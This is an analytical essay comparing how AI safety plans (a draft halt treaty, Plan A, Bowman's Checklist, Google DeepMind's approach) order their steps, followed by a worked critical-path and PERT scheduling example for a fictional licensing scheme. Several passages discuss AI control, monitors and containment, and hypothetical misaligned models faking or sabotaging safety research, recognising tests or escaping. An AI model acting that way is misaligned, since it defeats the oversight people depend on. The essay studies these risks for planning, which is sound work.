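Plan A also has a circular dependency, because people need trustworthy AI to do the alignment research that is supposed to make AI trustworthy. The proposed solution is control, which means containing the systems whatever their goals. Connections out of the data centres would be so slow that copying a model over them would take decades, and AI from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and alert human monitors. Scher and colleagues think that early systems are unlikely to be aligned and that people are unlikely to be able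 to get useful work from misaligned ones. They add that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while stronger ones are more dangerous to create. Even with containment, people would need a way to recognise bad research, because a misaligned system might fake it, as Alexander accepts.

### Where the three orders differ

All three plans impose restrictions before verification is mature. Once verification works, the draft treaty allows owners to switch existing models back on, and Plan A allows companies to train new ones. Plan A's first pause would probably need only a check that chips are running existing models, not training new ones. That seems a reasonable place to start, because the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing power, its location and its division between training and use among the things inspectors could verify now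 or soon.

Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop, but this need not lengthen the pause if work starts before the agreement. If governments agreed in 2029 and engineers started only then, training could not resume before 2030 or 2031. If engineers started in 2027, the technology could be ready when the deal was signed, and the length of the pause would depend on the negotiations over the joint regime. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that early research can also make agreement more likely by reducing costs and security concerns. Early work on verification would therefore be useful even if a treaty seemed unlikely.

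A Narrow Path is the clearest example of a plan in which national law comes before a treaty. Scher and colleagues recommend some domestic measures now, such as tracking chips, but in their examples of binding law the treaty comes first. The United States, for instance, passed its implementing act for the Chemical Weapons Convention after ratifying the convention. That order would be risky with a 120-day deadline, because a government needs legal power to make owners report their chips before it can compile the list. A legislature could remove this legal dependency by passing a conditional law in advance. Plan A starts by tightening existing export controls, though its joint regime would need far wider powers over companies.

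The plans differ most on when to do alignment research. A Narrow Path places the main scientific effort after both earlier phases. Scher and colleagues fund safety research from their first stage and make it the main task once the halt is in force, and ending the halt depends on that research. Plan A delays most of the research until stronger AI can help with it. Researchers who expect little help from AI have no reason to accept that dependency, because in their view the resumed training adds danger without shortening the critical path.

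### How long the treaty would have to last

The AI Futures Project calls a lasting halt "Plan S" and treats it as a serious alternative to Plan A that might even be better. The project would prefer Plan S if the deal were stable and early scaling either did little for safety or added more risk than it removed. It favours Plan A because it expects even a well-run halt to collapse into another dangerous race, plausibly within a decade or so. Alexander points to the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and its successor, which held for a few decades until the successor expired in 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

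Scher and colleagues also concede that their agreement may not last as long as it is needed, but they draw a different conclusion. Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, they argue that governments should prepare for a long halt and shorten it if the problem proves easier. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's authors put the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 per cent. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 per cent annually, and the agreement would have a 27 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and a 14 per cent chance of lasting 30.

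Suppose, using invented research times, that alignment takes 25 years under a halt and 10 years with AI help under Plan A, and that the world is lost if the treaty fails first. At the risk implied by the 48 per cent estimate, the treaty would last long enough for the halt to succeed in about 20 per cent of cases, and for Plan A in 52 per cent. The halt would be the better choice only if Plan A's extra training carried a catastrophe risk of more than about 60 per cent. If the treaty's annual risk of failure were only 1 per cent, those chances would rise to 78 per cent for the halt and 90 per cent for Plan A, and an added risk of 14 per cent would be enough to make the halt the better choice.

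This calculation assumes that both treaties have the same annual risk, which is doubtful. Plan A leaves more chips in the world for a renewed race, but under a halt that dismantled most chips, a small hidden stock would give a cheating state a bigger advantage. How long a treaty lasts also depends partly on its design. Scher and colleagues discourage withdrawal by requiring states to give up their chips. Plan A puts each side's new data centres in countries where its rival could more easily seize them, with the expectation that the owner would destroy the chips before the rival could take them.

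The risk of secret AI development also limits how long Plan A can take. According to Alexander, the project estimates that a government secretly using 1.5 per cent of its chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. If the deal is made in 2029, a handover in 2040 has little or no float.

Defenders of a long halt reply that governments do not have to choose the pace of AI development early. If governments can hold development to a deliberate speed in the 2030s, they could also do so after a 30-year halt. This reply is sound if the treaty lasts that long and governments can still enforce it.

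### Objections to Plan A's order

Critics object to building more data centres before anyone has solved alignment. Tom Davidson compares the extra computing power to dry tinder, since a government could quickly redirect it to a race if the deal broke down. Larsen answers that the expansion is worthwhile only if three conditions, joined by AND links, all hold: fast scaling has large benefits, verification is reliable, and both sides can count on the chips being destroyed when the deal ends. A contributor from Lightcone, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, proposed restricting the supply of chips instead, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years by itself. The AI Futures Project prefers the opposite because algorithms spread to secret projects and chips don't, which makes progress from chips safer. It accepts, however, that limits on chips would be easier to enforce.

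Another commenter argued that limits on data centres come too late in the chain if researchers can still publish. Someone might find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms. The authors reply that the plan includes substantial efforts to slow such progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases. They are open to stricter limits if there is political will for them. This is a good reason to be open about safety evidence, but a single published breakthrough could still make the later steps impossible to enforce.

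Some supporters of a longer halt would use the time to raise human intelligence. One author replies that greatly raising the whole population's intelligence is almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60, even under a lasting ban on AI development. If that is right, a halt that waits for this step would need a treaty lasting generations. It might be possible to enhance a small group of researchers sooner, but the author doubts that enhancement matters more than other improvements, such as better public understanding of the risks.

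The political objection concerns the first link. Friedman reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and argues that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. A reader of the announcement added that a government convinced of the danger might take over the AI companies, which the scenario leaves out. The project agrees that the plan probably won't happen, but defends the scenario as something to aim for and recommends preparing for several routes at once.

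The project also expects political will to grow as AI's effects become more visible, but secret projects become more dangerous the later a deal begins. In the scenario, the deal starts about a year before AI can take over programmers' work, and the project says an earlier start would be even better. Waiting therefore makes the deal easier to reach but the later steps harder, and a planner who waits for the politics to improve could leave too little time for everything that depends on the deal.

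## The order of steps in plans built on AI developers' own work

AI developers can start work on safety without a treaty, but their plans have the same circular dependency as Plan A, because they also expect AI systems to do much of the research that will make stronger systems safe. A company's critical path therefore includes a period when its models are capable enough to help with this research but not yet too dangerous to use, and nobody knows how long that period will last.

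### Bowman's three chapters

Samuel Bowman led a technical safety research group at Anthropic when he wrote *The Checklist* (2024), a list of what he thought a leading developer would have to achieve for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well. The list was his own view, not a company commitment. He divided the work into chapters according to the ability of the developer's best models, with transformative AI as the dividing line. Transformative AI could take over any job that a person can do remotely, including AI research. He thought it would probably arrive by the end of the decade, if it was possible at all.

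| Chapter | The developer's best models | What the developer must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | Not yet transformative | Good but imperfect alignment; safeguards that hold even if a model tries to do harm; protection of its models from all but the most sophisticated state thieves; tests for the next level of danger; draft safety cases; readiness to pause |
| 2. Making the AI do the homework | Transformative, but not far beyond people | Protection from the best-resourced state thieves; a complete solution to alignment for superhuman AI |
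| 3. Life after transformative AI | Broadly superhuman | No listed tasks |

The standard for alignment rises sharply between the first two chapters. In the first, Bowman accepts a small risk of misalignment, because people would not yet trust AI with the most important decisions and would probably catch bad behaviour before it became a catastrophe. By the end of the second, the developer must have "fully, perfectly solved the core challenges of alignment", or done something almost as hard that also rules out a catastrophic loss of control. This milestone has no exit criterion, like "alignment is solved by 2028". AI researchers would do most of the work, while people tried to understand it well enough to judge the results. Bowman thought that superhuman systems might follow transformative ones within a few months or years, so the phase containing this hardest milestone could be very short.

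The order of the security goals is also doubtful. By Bowman's definition, models can already replace AI researchers when Chapter 2 begins, and he expected such models to be among the most sought-after resources in history. If the developer only starts building its strongest protection then, a rival state could steal the model before that protection is ready. A planner could make the protection an exit criterion for Chapter 1, but Bowman thought that even the weaker Chapter 1 standard was roughly the most Anthropic could manage without seriously hampering its research and products.

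He also made staying close to the frontier perhaps the top priority of Chapter 1, subject to strict safety conditions, because a company without the best models would have little to contribute. The safety work then depends on progress in capabilities, which also brings Chapter 2 closer. Anthropic loses little preparation time by keeping up if rivals would reach that point just as soon anyway, but it shortens that time if its own models help to set the pace.

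The plan also needs several widely trusted organisations outside the company to judge developers' safety cases. Bowman called this the most urgent safety issue that Anthropic could not directly address, since the judges must have no conflict of interest with the companies.

### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the Google DeepMind plan whose conditions Dickens counted. The plan covers AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves superintelligence for later.

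To prevent misuse, the developer tests whether a model could cause severe harm, adds safeguards if it could, and then asks a red team, people who act as attackers, to try to break them. There are two lines of defence against misalignment. First, researchers use AI to help people judge the work of AI, which they call amplified oversight, and train the model on those judgments. Second, in case the training has failed, the developer limits the model's access and monitors what it does, as it would with an employee who may be disloyal.

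| Assumption | What rests on it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Developers keep using today's basic methods | Safeguards designed for today's training process | If progress stalls, so does the danger. If a new method takes over, much of the plan no longer applies |
| AI can surpass the best humans | The use of AI to supervise AI | People can do more of the supervision themselves |
| Powerful AI may arrive by 2030, or much later | A preference for safeguards that developers can apply at short notice | With more time, slower research might have given better protection |
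| AI may greatly speed up AI research | Growing use of AI in safety research | Researchers have longer to react |
| Capabilities grow without large jumps, relative to computing power and research effort | Testing methods on existing models and postponing work on much stronger ones | Developers face dangers they have not prepared for |

Only the first and last assumptions could make the plan fail if they are wrong. The others are mostly precautions, and if they are wrong, the company has prepared for a harder problem than it faces.

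Shah and colleagues allow for some jumps in capability, but they assume that these will not be too large, too frequent or too general. They cite research that predicted average scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. This is reasonable evidence that general ability grows gradually, but 20 points is a wide margin of error when a safeguard must be ready at a particular level of capability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, called the assumption about jumps "scary as all hell".

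Gradual growth could also be fast. The assumption is that capabilities grow gradually relative to the effort that goes into them, and that effort could grow very quickly if AI takes over the research. A developer might foresee every step and still have only weeks between steps.

The plan addresses this by using AI for safety research too. But for the foreseeable future, Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capability research at roughly similar rates, because both involve tasks such as running experiments. As an invented example, suppose that at today's pace developers would need five years to build superhuman AI and six to learn how to align it. If AI makes both kinds of research five times faster, they take 12 months and about 14 months, so the safety work still finishes later. If safety research becomes five times faster but capability research only three times, capability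 research takes 20 months and the safety work has more than five months of float. The same arithmetic applies to Bowman's second chapter. The outcome depends partly on how managers divide computing power between the two kinds of research, which they can decide without a scientific breakthrough.

Either line of defence might be enough to prevent severe harm. But Shah and colleagues also plan for what they call bootstrapping, in which aligned AI systems align their successors, and for that only the first line is enough. The second line may stop a misaligned model from escaping, but it can't make the model try its best at research, and people may find it hard to tell whether the model has sabotaged the results.

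Google DeepMind has since developed the second line further. *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026) describes a 35-page roadmap of some 15 safeguards for containing the company's own AI agents if alignment fails. The company labels the roadmap version 0.1 and hopes to add it to its broader safety framework once it matures. A prototype monitor had already examined about a million coding tasks, and most of the events it flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness rather than hostile intent. The roadmap also covers sabotage of safety research, and the company accepts that flawed results presented persuasively are among the hardest threats to detect. Better safeguards would make severe harm less likely, but bootstrapping would still depend on successful training.

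### What became of the 2024 plan

*Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from April 2026, reconstructs "the plan" as its author had understood it two years earlier. The first stage was to gain time, mainly through companies' promises to halt if their models became too dangerous. A less popular alternative was for one company to build a lead of many months and use it to work on safety. In the second stage, developers would build AI that could make researchers two or three times as productive, and learn to align or control it well enough for that work. In the third, people would use this labour to find technical and political solutions for superintelligence. One commenter objected that this was the plan of a group around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and that others in the field were pursuing different ones.

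The preferred way of buying time largely failed. The second part of *Have we already lost?*, whose author helped write the original proposal for such promises, concludes that companies are unlikely to keep them voluntarily. Most other developers adopted looser policies than Anthropic's, many of which didn't mention ending a deployment, and Anthropic later relaxed its own. AI progress was fast, and the US government came to oppose AI safety policy openly. The alternative looked better than it had in 2024, when many people doubted that Anthropic could keep up with richer rivals. By 2026 its best models were competitive with OpenAI's, which made a useful lead more plausible.

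In the second stage, ambitious research, including attempts to work out in detail how models compute their answers, mostly did not pay off, but simple, practical methods kept working on more capable models than some people expected. The third part of *Have we already lost?* reported in April 2026 that nobody had yet seen models deliberately try to sabotage a developer's internal work.

People had planned the third stage least, and many hoped to improvise it. But the first two stages were valuable mainly because of the third, since extra months help little unless someone knows what to ask the AI systems to do. Planners working backward from the end would have seen this gap in 2024.

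The author nevertheless thinks the answer to the title's question is no. Almost nobody wants to die because of misaligned AI, and the American public remains very sceptical of the technology, though mainly because of power use and jobs. Real examples of danger have also made the risks harder to dismiss. These are reasons to think a new plan could succeed, but they do little to make the promises behind the old plan more reliable.

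The author also believes that so much of the AI safety community's talent is at Anthropic that the community hardly exists independently. One commenter called this an exaggeration. If the claim is even partly right, a plan that seems to have several routes may depend on the judgment of a single company. A mistake by that company could damage the research, its lead over rivals and the example it sets for other developers all at once.

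### Depth-first plans and the arithmetic of conditions

Dickens calls plans like these depth-first, because each step relies on the success of the one before. Of the eight conditions he finds in Google DeepMind's plan, two concern the pace of progress, two concern whether people can recognise dangerous capabilities, and four concern bootstrapping. One of these four is that AI useful enough to solve alignment does not itself threaten humanity's existence. Dickens also suggests that such AI might be unable to solve alignment if people need moral advances before they can specify how AI should behave, and unaligned AI cannot help with those advances.

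Fallbacks would considerably raise such a plan's chance of success. If the plan needs eight independent conditions to hold, each with a 90 per cent chance, it has a 43 per cent chance of succeeding. Giving each condition a fallback that works half the time it is needed raises the chance for each step to 95 per cent (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) and for the whole plan to 66 per cent.

The conditions in a real plan are rarely all equally likely to hold, and a fallback helps most where the plan is weakest. Suppose six conditions each have a 95 per cent chance of holding and two each have a 60 per cent chance, which gives the plan a 26 per cent chance of success. Adding the same kind of fallback to each of the six strong conditions raises this to only 31 per cent, while adding it to each of the two weak ones raises it to 47 per cent.

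Dickens wants companies to publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed, and governments to require plans for different speeds of AI progress. The broadest plan he knows of is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who helped write the draft treaty. It considers four possible futures and favours building the means to halt AI development, which in Dickens's reading depends on the fewest conditions. However, a plan that depends on one condition with a 20 per cent chance of being met is less likely to succeed than a plan that depends on eight independent conditions with a 90 per cent chance each.

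A plan can also have more than one acceptable ending. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, written for an imaginary developer called Magma, allows for an ending in which AI takes over the work of human researchers and another in which developers agree on a long pause. Magma could work towards both for some time before it had to choose.

All these figures change if the conditions are correlated. If eight conditions each have a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold can be anywhere from 20 per cent, if no two ever fail together, to 90 per cent, if they always fail together. If there is an 8 per cent chance of a sudden jump in capabilities that would break all eight, and they are otherwise independent, each can still have a 90 per cent chance overall, but the plan's chance is 77 per cent instead of 43. If the jump would also defeat the fallbacks, they add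 only 7 percentage points, compared with 23 when the failures are independent. A critic who ignores correlation may therefore underestimate the plan's chance of success and overestimate how much fallbacks would improve it.

Some of the listed conditions may also be unnecessary, depending on the goal. Shah and colleagues say their approach is not primarily aimed at producing AI that can do safety research, although developers could adapt it for that purpose. If success means avoiding severe harm from the systems the plan covers, the four bootstrapping conditions might not be needed. The remaining four, at 90 per cent each, would give a 66 per cent chance of success. If success means aligned superintelligence, which is how Dickens judges the plan, all eight are needed. Shah and colleagues expect AI to do the vast majority of the thinking in safety research eventually, so they can postpone the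 bootstrapping conditions but probably not avoid them.

The number of conditions also depends partly on the writer's taste. Shah and colleagues list five assumptions, while Dickens lists eight conditions and says there are many more. Splitting each of the eight into three parts and giving every part a 90 per cent chance would lower the result to 8 per cent without any change in the plan. Each part would need a chance of about 96.5 per cent to leave the result unchanged.

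A planner can avoid both the correlation problem and the splitting problem by taking the conditions in order and estimating how likely each one is if all the earlier ones hold. These estimates are still guesses, but multiplying them gives the chance that all the conditions hold, however closely related the conditions are and however finely they are divided. For example, a planner might give "there will be enough time to respond" a 70 per cent chance by itself, but 90 per cent after assuming that capabilities won't jump.

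### Phases set by capability or by date

Bowman's chapters begin when models reach certain abilities, so the safeguards fall due when those models arrive, even if forecasts of the date are wrong. Shah and colleagues cite surveys that asked AI researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. A company that had tied its safeguards to the first date would have had to move them 13 years earlier.

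A plan divided into phases depends on someone noticing when each phase begins. Bowman expected the second chapter to begin gradually and somewhat ambiguously, and he warned that models might by then recognise tests and influence the results. A model that wrote software better than any engineer but remained poor at other remote jobs would also fall short of his definition of transformative AI, even though it would already be speeding up AI research. He acknowledged that his chapters assume that danger rises in step with capability, and he took his list of goals more seriously than the division into chapters.

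A phase defined by model capability also begins whether or not the earlier work is complete. Bowman expected many Chapter 1 tasks to be unfinished when Chapter 2 arrived. A manager working to dates can see that a task is six months late, but a developer following the chapters may discover the delay only when the dangerous model exists. To hold back the next phase, the company needs a gate, such as the thresholds that some developers set for training or releasing models.

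Planners still need some forecast of dates, because safeguards take time to build. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has found that the length of the tasks AI can complete grows exponentially. Suppose a security upgrade takes 18 months and must be ready when models can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours. If task length doubles every six months, it will double three times during the work, so engineers must start when models can handle 20-hour tasks. If it doubles every four months, they must start when models can handle tasks of about 7 hours, and a company that waited until models could handle 20-hour tasks would finish six months late. The planner can express the trigger as a capability, but needs a forecast of dates to choose it. Bowman wanted better forecasts of dangerous capabilities partly because, without them, developers have to guess how large a safety margin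 to leave.

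## A worked critical path for a licensing scheme

A licensing scheme for very large training runs needs a law, as the treaty plans do, and reliable tests of dangerous abilities, as the developers' plans do. It is small enough to schedule by hand. The plan below and all its durations are fictional. Whether anyone could know such durations for real research or legislation is a separate question.

Once the scheme is in place, no company in the country starts a very large training run without an independently reviewed safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to deployment, but a licence to train has to be granted before there is a finished system to examine. The safety case would therefore have to cover the run itself, including which abilities the developer expects, how it will test for them during training and what would make it stop the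 run. The plan is complete when licences become compulsory, on the day the pilot reviews end.

| Step | Months | Can start after | Reason for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Pass the law | 18 | – | – |
| B. Develop evaluation methods | 12 | – | – |
| C. Write the technical standard | 15 | B | The standard has to say which tests count |
| D. Staff the regulator | 6 | A | The law creates the posts and the budget |
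| E. Accredit reviewers | 6 | C and D | Officials need a standard to examine reviewers against |
| F. Pilot reviews | 4 | E | Only accredited reviewers may take part |

A bill before the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, proposes something similar. It would require companies that train frontier models to undergo review by independent verification organisations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, and it had not yet had a hearing by mid-September.

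### The forward pass

In the forward pass, which finds the earliest dates, steps A and B both start at month 0 because they depend on no other step. The law passes at month 18 and the evaluation methods are ready at month 12. The standard is ready at month 27 (12 + 15), and the regulator has its staff by month 24 (18 + 6). Accreditation needs both, so it starts at month 27, the later of the two dates, and ends at month 33. The pilots take another 4 months, so the plan finishes at month 37.

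GAO's *Appendix IV* applies the same rule to a new house, where workers cannot test the furnace until both the electricity and gas meters are in place. GAO counts in whole working days, so a two-day test that starts on 28 January finishes on 29 January, and the formula for the finish date subtracts a day. A schedule that counts elapsed months from zero does not need that correction.

### The backward pass and float

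The backward pass finds the latest dates, starting from month 37. The pilots must start by month 33, so accreditation must start by month 27 and end by month 33. The standard and the staffing must be complete before accreditation starts, so they are also due by month 27. Staffing takes 6 months, so the law must pass by month 21. The standard takes 15 months, so the evaluation methods must be ready by month 12.

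| Step | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest start | Latest finish | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Law | 0 | 18 | 3 | 21 | 3 |
| B. Evaluation methods | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| C. Standard | 12 | 27 | 12 | 27 | 0 |
| D. Regulator | 18 | 24 | 21 | 27 | 3 |
| E. Accreditation | 27 | 33 | 27 | 33 | 0 |
| F. Pilots | 33 | 37 | 33 | 37 | 0 |

Each step in this plan has at most one successor. A step with several successors must finish in time for whichever has to start first. In GAO's house-building example, the plumbing test must start by 28 January, but the furnace test can wait until the 29th. Both tests need the gas meter, so workers must install it by the 27th.

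Float is the difference between a step's latest and earliest finish. It is zero for B, C, E and F, which make up the critical path. The law and the regulator share the same 3 months of float. If the law passes at month 21, the regulator has to hire its staff within 6 months or the whole plan slips. If the minister and the recruitment manager are each told they have 3 months to spare, both could use them, and the plan would finish 3 months late.

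GAO's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) calls steps with only slightly more float than the critical path "near-critical" and advises managers to watch both closely. The law and regulator steps have 3 months of float in a 37-month plan, so they would probably count as near-critical.

### A late law and a faster standard

If the law slips by 6 months, it passes at month 24, the regulator is ready at month 30, and accreditation runs from month 30 to month 36. The plan finishes at month 40, only 3 months late, because float absorbs the rest of the slip. The critical path is now A-D-E-F, which includes passing the law. The evaluation methods and the standard share 3 months of float, so extra money for either would no longer bring the licences sooner.

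If the law still takes 18 months but the standard takes 5 months less, the standard is ready at month 22. The regulator is not ready until month 24, so accreditation starts then and the plan finishes at month 34, only 3 months earlier than before. To finish the full 5 months earlier, the plan would also need the law to pass 2 months early. Without the faster standard, passing the law 2 months early would not have shortened the plan, so the value of speeding up one step depends on what happens to the others.

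### Three-point estimates

So far, every duration has been a single number. PERT uses three estimates for each duration, and a planner might give the following ones for the licensing scheme, in months.

| Step | Optimistic | Most likely | Pessimistic | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Law | 9 | 18 | 45 | 21 | 6.0 |
| B. Evaluation methods | 6 | 12 | 30 | 14 | 4.0 |
| C. Standard | 10 | 15 | 32 | 17 | 3.7 |
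| D. Regulator | 4 | 6 | 14 | 7 | 1.7 |
| E. Accreditation | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0.7 |
| F. Pilots | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.3 |

PERT calculates the mean as (o + 4m + p)/6, where o, m and p are the optimistic, most likely and pessimistic values. For the law, this is (9 + 72 + 45)/6, or 21 months. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the outcome may vary, is (p − o)/6, or 6 months for the law. Dividing by six treats the two extremes as six standard deviations apart. This is roughly true of a bell-shaped distribution, where almost every outcome lies within three standard deviations of the mean.

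The plan is now longer, although the most likely durations are the same as before. The law could finish 9 months earlier than its most likely date or 27 months later, so its mean duration is 21 months rather than the most likely 18. The means on the path B-C-E-F add up to 41 months, 4 more than the original schedule, and those on A-D-E-F add up to 38. Under PERT, the critical path therefore stays the same, and the plan is expected to finish at month 41.

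PERT calculates the uncertainty of a whole path by squaring the standard deviations of its activities, adding the squares and taking the square root, which gives about 5.5 months for B-C-E-F. If the total duration follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the path has a 50 per cent chance of finishing by month 41 and about a 23 per cent chance of finishing by month 37, the date a planner would get by using only the most likely values.

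These numbers all depend on the estimates in the table. GAO wants the people responsible for each activity to be able to explain its resource estimates, and warns that without such a justification a schedule "may falsely convey accuracy".

### Merge bias

Even month 41 is too early, because PERT accounts for only one path. Accreditation has to wait for two uncertain chains, and the one that is longer on average will not always finish last. The extra delay where such chains meet is called merge bias. For example, one die averages 3.5, but the higher of two dice averages about 4.5.

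The chain B-C delivers the standard at month 31 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.4 months. The chain A-D delivers a staffed regulator at month 28 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.2 months. If the chains are independent and roughly normal, the regulator will be later than the standard in about 36 per cent of cases, and in those cases accreditation starts an average of 5.6 months after the standard is ready. Averaged over all cases, the delay is about 2 months (0.36 × 5.6), which moves the expected start of accreditation from month 31 to month 33 and the expected finish of the plan from month 41 to month 43.

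Merge bias has an even larger effect on the chance of meeting the original schedule. The standard has a 23 per cent chance of being ready by month 27, and the regulator a 44 per cent chance. Accreditation can start then only if both are ready, which has about a 10 per cent chance (0.23 × 0.44). The chance of meeting PERT's date of month 41 is about 34 per cent, not 50. An official who wanted an 80 per cent chance of meeting a promised date would have to promise month 47, ten months after the date in the first schedule.

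GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives a simpler case, in which two independent paths that each have a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time have a 36 per cent chance of both doing so. A third such path reduces this to 22 per cent. In the schedule for a US Coast Guard ship, 57 predecessors converged on the preliminary delivery, yet neither the Coast Guard nor the shipbuilder had analysed the schedule's risks. If 57 independent paths each had a 99 per cent chance of being on time, there would be a 56 per cent chance that all of them were.

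Critics of PERT identified this fault long ago. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a project in which PERT made a manager's chances of finishing on time look very good when they were very poor. The bias is considerable when parallel paths vary widely and have similar mean durations. The licensing plan's two chains vary widely, and their means are only 3 months apart. *Project schedule risk analysis* advises planners not to use PERT for risk analysis of any schedule with more than one parallel path, and almost every real project has such a schedule.

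The usual remedy, which GAO accepts, is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random duration for each step from its range, works out the finish date with a forward pass and repeats this thousands of times. In each run, accreditation waits for whichever chain finishes later, so the results include merge bias. The simulation can also use lopsided distributions like those in the table, whose skew the normal approximation ignores, but it does not make the estimates more accurate.

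### Where help shortens the plan

A campaign to pass the law sooner may be worth funding even though the law is not on the critical path, provided that a month saved there costs less than about half as much as a month saved on the standard. In the simple schedule, saving a month on the evaluation methods or the standard brings the finish forward by a month, up to a limit of 3 months, while saving a month on the law or the regulator gains nothing. When the schedule allows for uncertainty, a month saved on the evaluation methods or the standard gains about 0.6 of a month on average, and a month saved on the law or the regulator gains about a third of a month.

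Nothing runs alongside accreditation or the pilots, so a month saved on either brings the finish forward by a full month, whichever chain turns out to be late. Funders could easily overlook these steps because they are among the least dramatic in the plan. A legislature can pass a law before the people needed to check compliance are in place. About a year after California passed a law requiring frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) concluded that the state would need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

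Changing the dependencies between steps can help as much as shortening the steps. GAO's *Path Convergence* advises planners to check whether any step with a great many predecessors needs them all. Perhaps an existing accreditation agency could examine reviewers without waiting for the new regulator, which would then be needed only for the pilots. This change would not shorten the single-number schedule, because accreditation would still have to wait until month 27 for the standard. But the float of the law and the regulator would rise from 3 months to 9, so they would delay the plan much less often. The expected finish would move from month 43 to between months 41 and 42.

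### Missing steps and shared staff

The critical path is only correct if the plan includes all the work. GAO warns that scheduling software will otherwise report the wrong path. The licensing plan has at least one serious omission, because it allows no time for developers to write their safety cases. Suppose they need 8 months once they have the standard. The first safety cases are then ready at month 35, so the pilots cannot start before then and the plan finishes at month 39 instead of 37. Accreditation now has 2 months of float, so a funder who paid to speed it up based on the original schedule would not have made the plan finish any earlier.

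The plan also leaves no time to fix problems that the pilots reveal. If there is a one-in-three chance that they expose a fault in the standard that takes 9 months to correct, the expected finish moves back by 3 months, although the actual delay would be either 9 months or none. Officials could decide in advance whether licensing would start on time with the faulty standard or wait for the correction.

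A plan can take longer if steps scheduled for the same time need the same people. The schedule has the regulator recruiting between months 18 and 24, while experts are still writing the standard. If few people in the country understand the tests well enough for either job, the regulator may have to wait and hire the standard's authors once they have finished. Recruitment then runs from month 27 to month 33, and the plan finishes at month 43. The two chains that looked parallel become a single critical path that includes every step except the law. GAO recommends assigning people and equipment to every activity and checking that they will be available when needed, which would reveal this conflict before anyone announced a date.

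### Delays with a common cause

PERT also treats delays as independent, although many have the same cause. If evaluation methods prove harder to develop than expected, the standard will probably take longer too, because its authors will have to argue about unsettled tests. If delays to the two steps were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of their chain would rise from 5.4 months to 7.7. The mean for the path B-C-E-F would still be 41 months, but the date by which it had an 80 per cent chance of finishing would be about 2 months later. GAO found the same pattern when it added strong correlations between related trades to a simulated house-building schedule. The date with a 50 per cent chance of completion moved by only a day, while the date with an 80 per cent chance moved from 4 March to 9 March.

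A single event, such as a change of government, might hold up both the law and the work on the standard. If the two chains have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they move in perfect step, the chance that accreditation can start at month 27 rises from 10 per cent to about 16 per cent. The expected finish improves from month 43 to month 42, because the chains are more often late together and accreditation spends less time waiting for the second after the first has finished. The estimate of 2 months for merge bias is therefore probably too high if the same politics govern both chains.

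Planners rarely have the data to calculate correlations. GAO describes an alternative in which they list the causes of delay and assign each one to every step it would affect. A planner might give a shortage of AI testing specialists a 30 per cent chance and assign it to the evaluation methods, the standard and the regulator. All three steps then take longer in each simulated run where the shortage occurs, so the planner doesn't have to guess the correlation between each pair.

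## Can research breakthroughs be scheduled?

The licensing schedule allowed 12 months for developing evaluation methods, or 30 at worst. Those figures could be sensible if researchers already know roughly how to build the tests. If nobody knows how to detect the ability being tested, the figures are guesses, but the forward pass uses them the same way it uses the time needed to hire staff.

### Applying, choosing and finding methods

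Some research applies a known method, such as running an established set of tests on a new model. The team can list the tasks and has done similar work, so its duration estimates are about as reliable as those for DuPont's plant shutdowns.

Other research tests candidate methods to find one that works. *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management* (Enright, Hamilton and Lehrer, 1990) describes how engineers on the Pershing missile, whose exhaust vanes wore away too fast, tested vanes made of different compounds until one didn't melt. If there are six compounds, each test takes a month and exactly one compound works, the search takes 3.5 months on average and six at most, but this estimate depends on one of the six working.

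The hardest research is a search for a method that nobody has yet. A planner cannot list the tasks in advance, because working out what they are is most of the job. PERT also requires a pessimistic estimate of how long each task will take, and no finite estimate covers the possibility that the search never succeeds. If the planner enters "eight years" anyway, the schedule assumes that the breakthrough will happen and treats only its date as uncertain.

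A project can also change from one kind of work to another. If all six compounds had melted, the engineers would have needed a new idea, and the six-month limit would no longer have applied.

### A chance of success by a date

A planner can estimate the chance that researchers will find a missing method by a given date. If they have a 10 per cent chance of success in each year that the problem remains open, they have a 34 per cent chance of solving it within four years. The median time to a solution is 6.6 years. The chance that the problem is still open is 35 per cent after ten years (0.9 to the power of 10) and 12 per cent after twenty.

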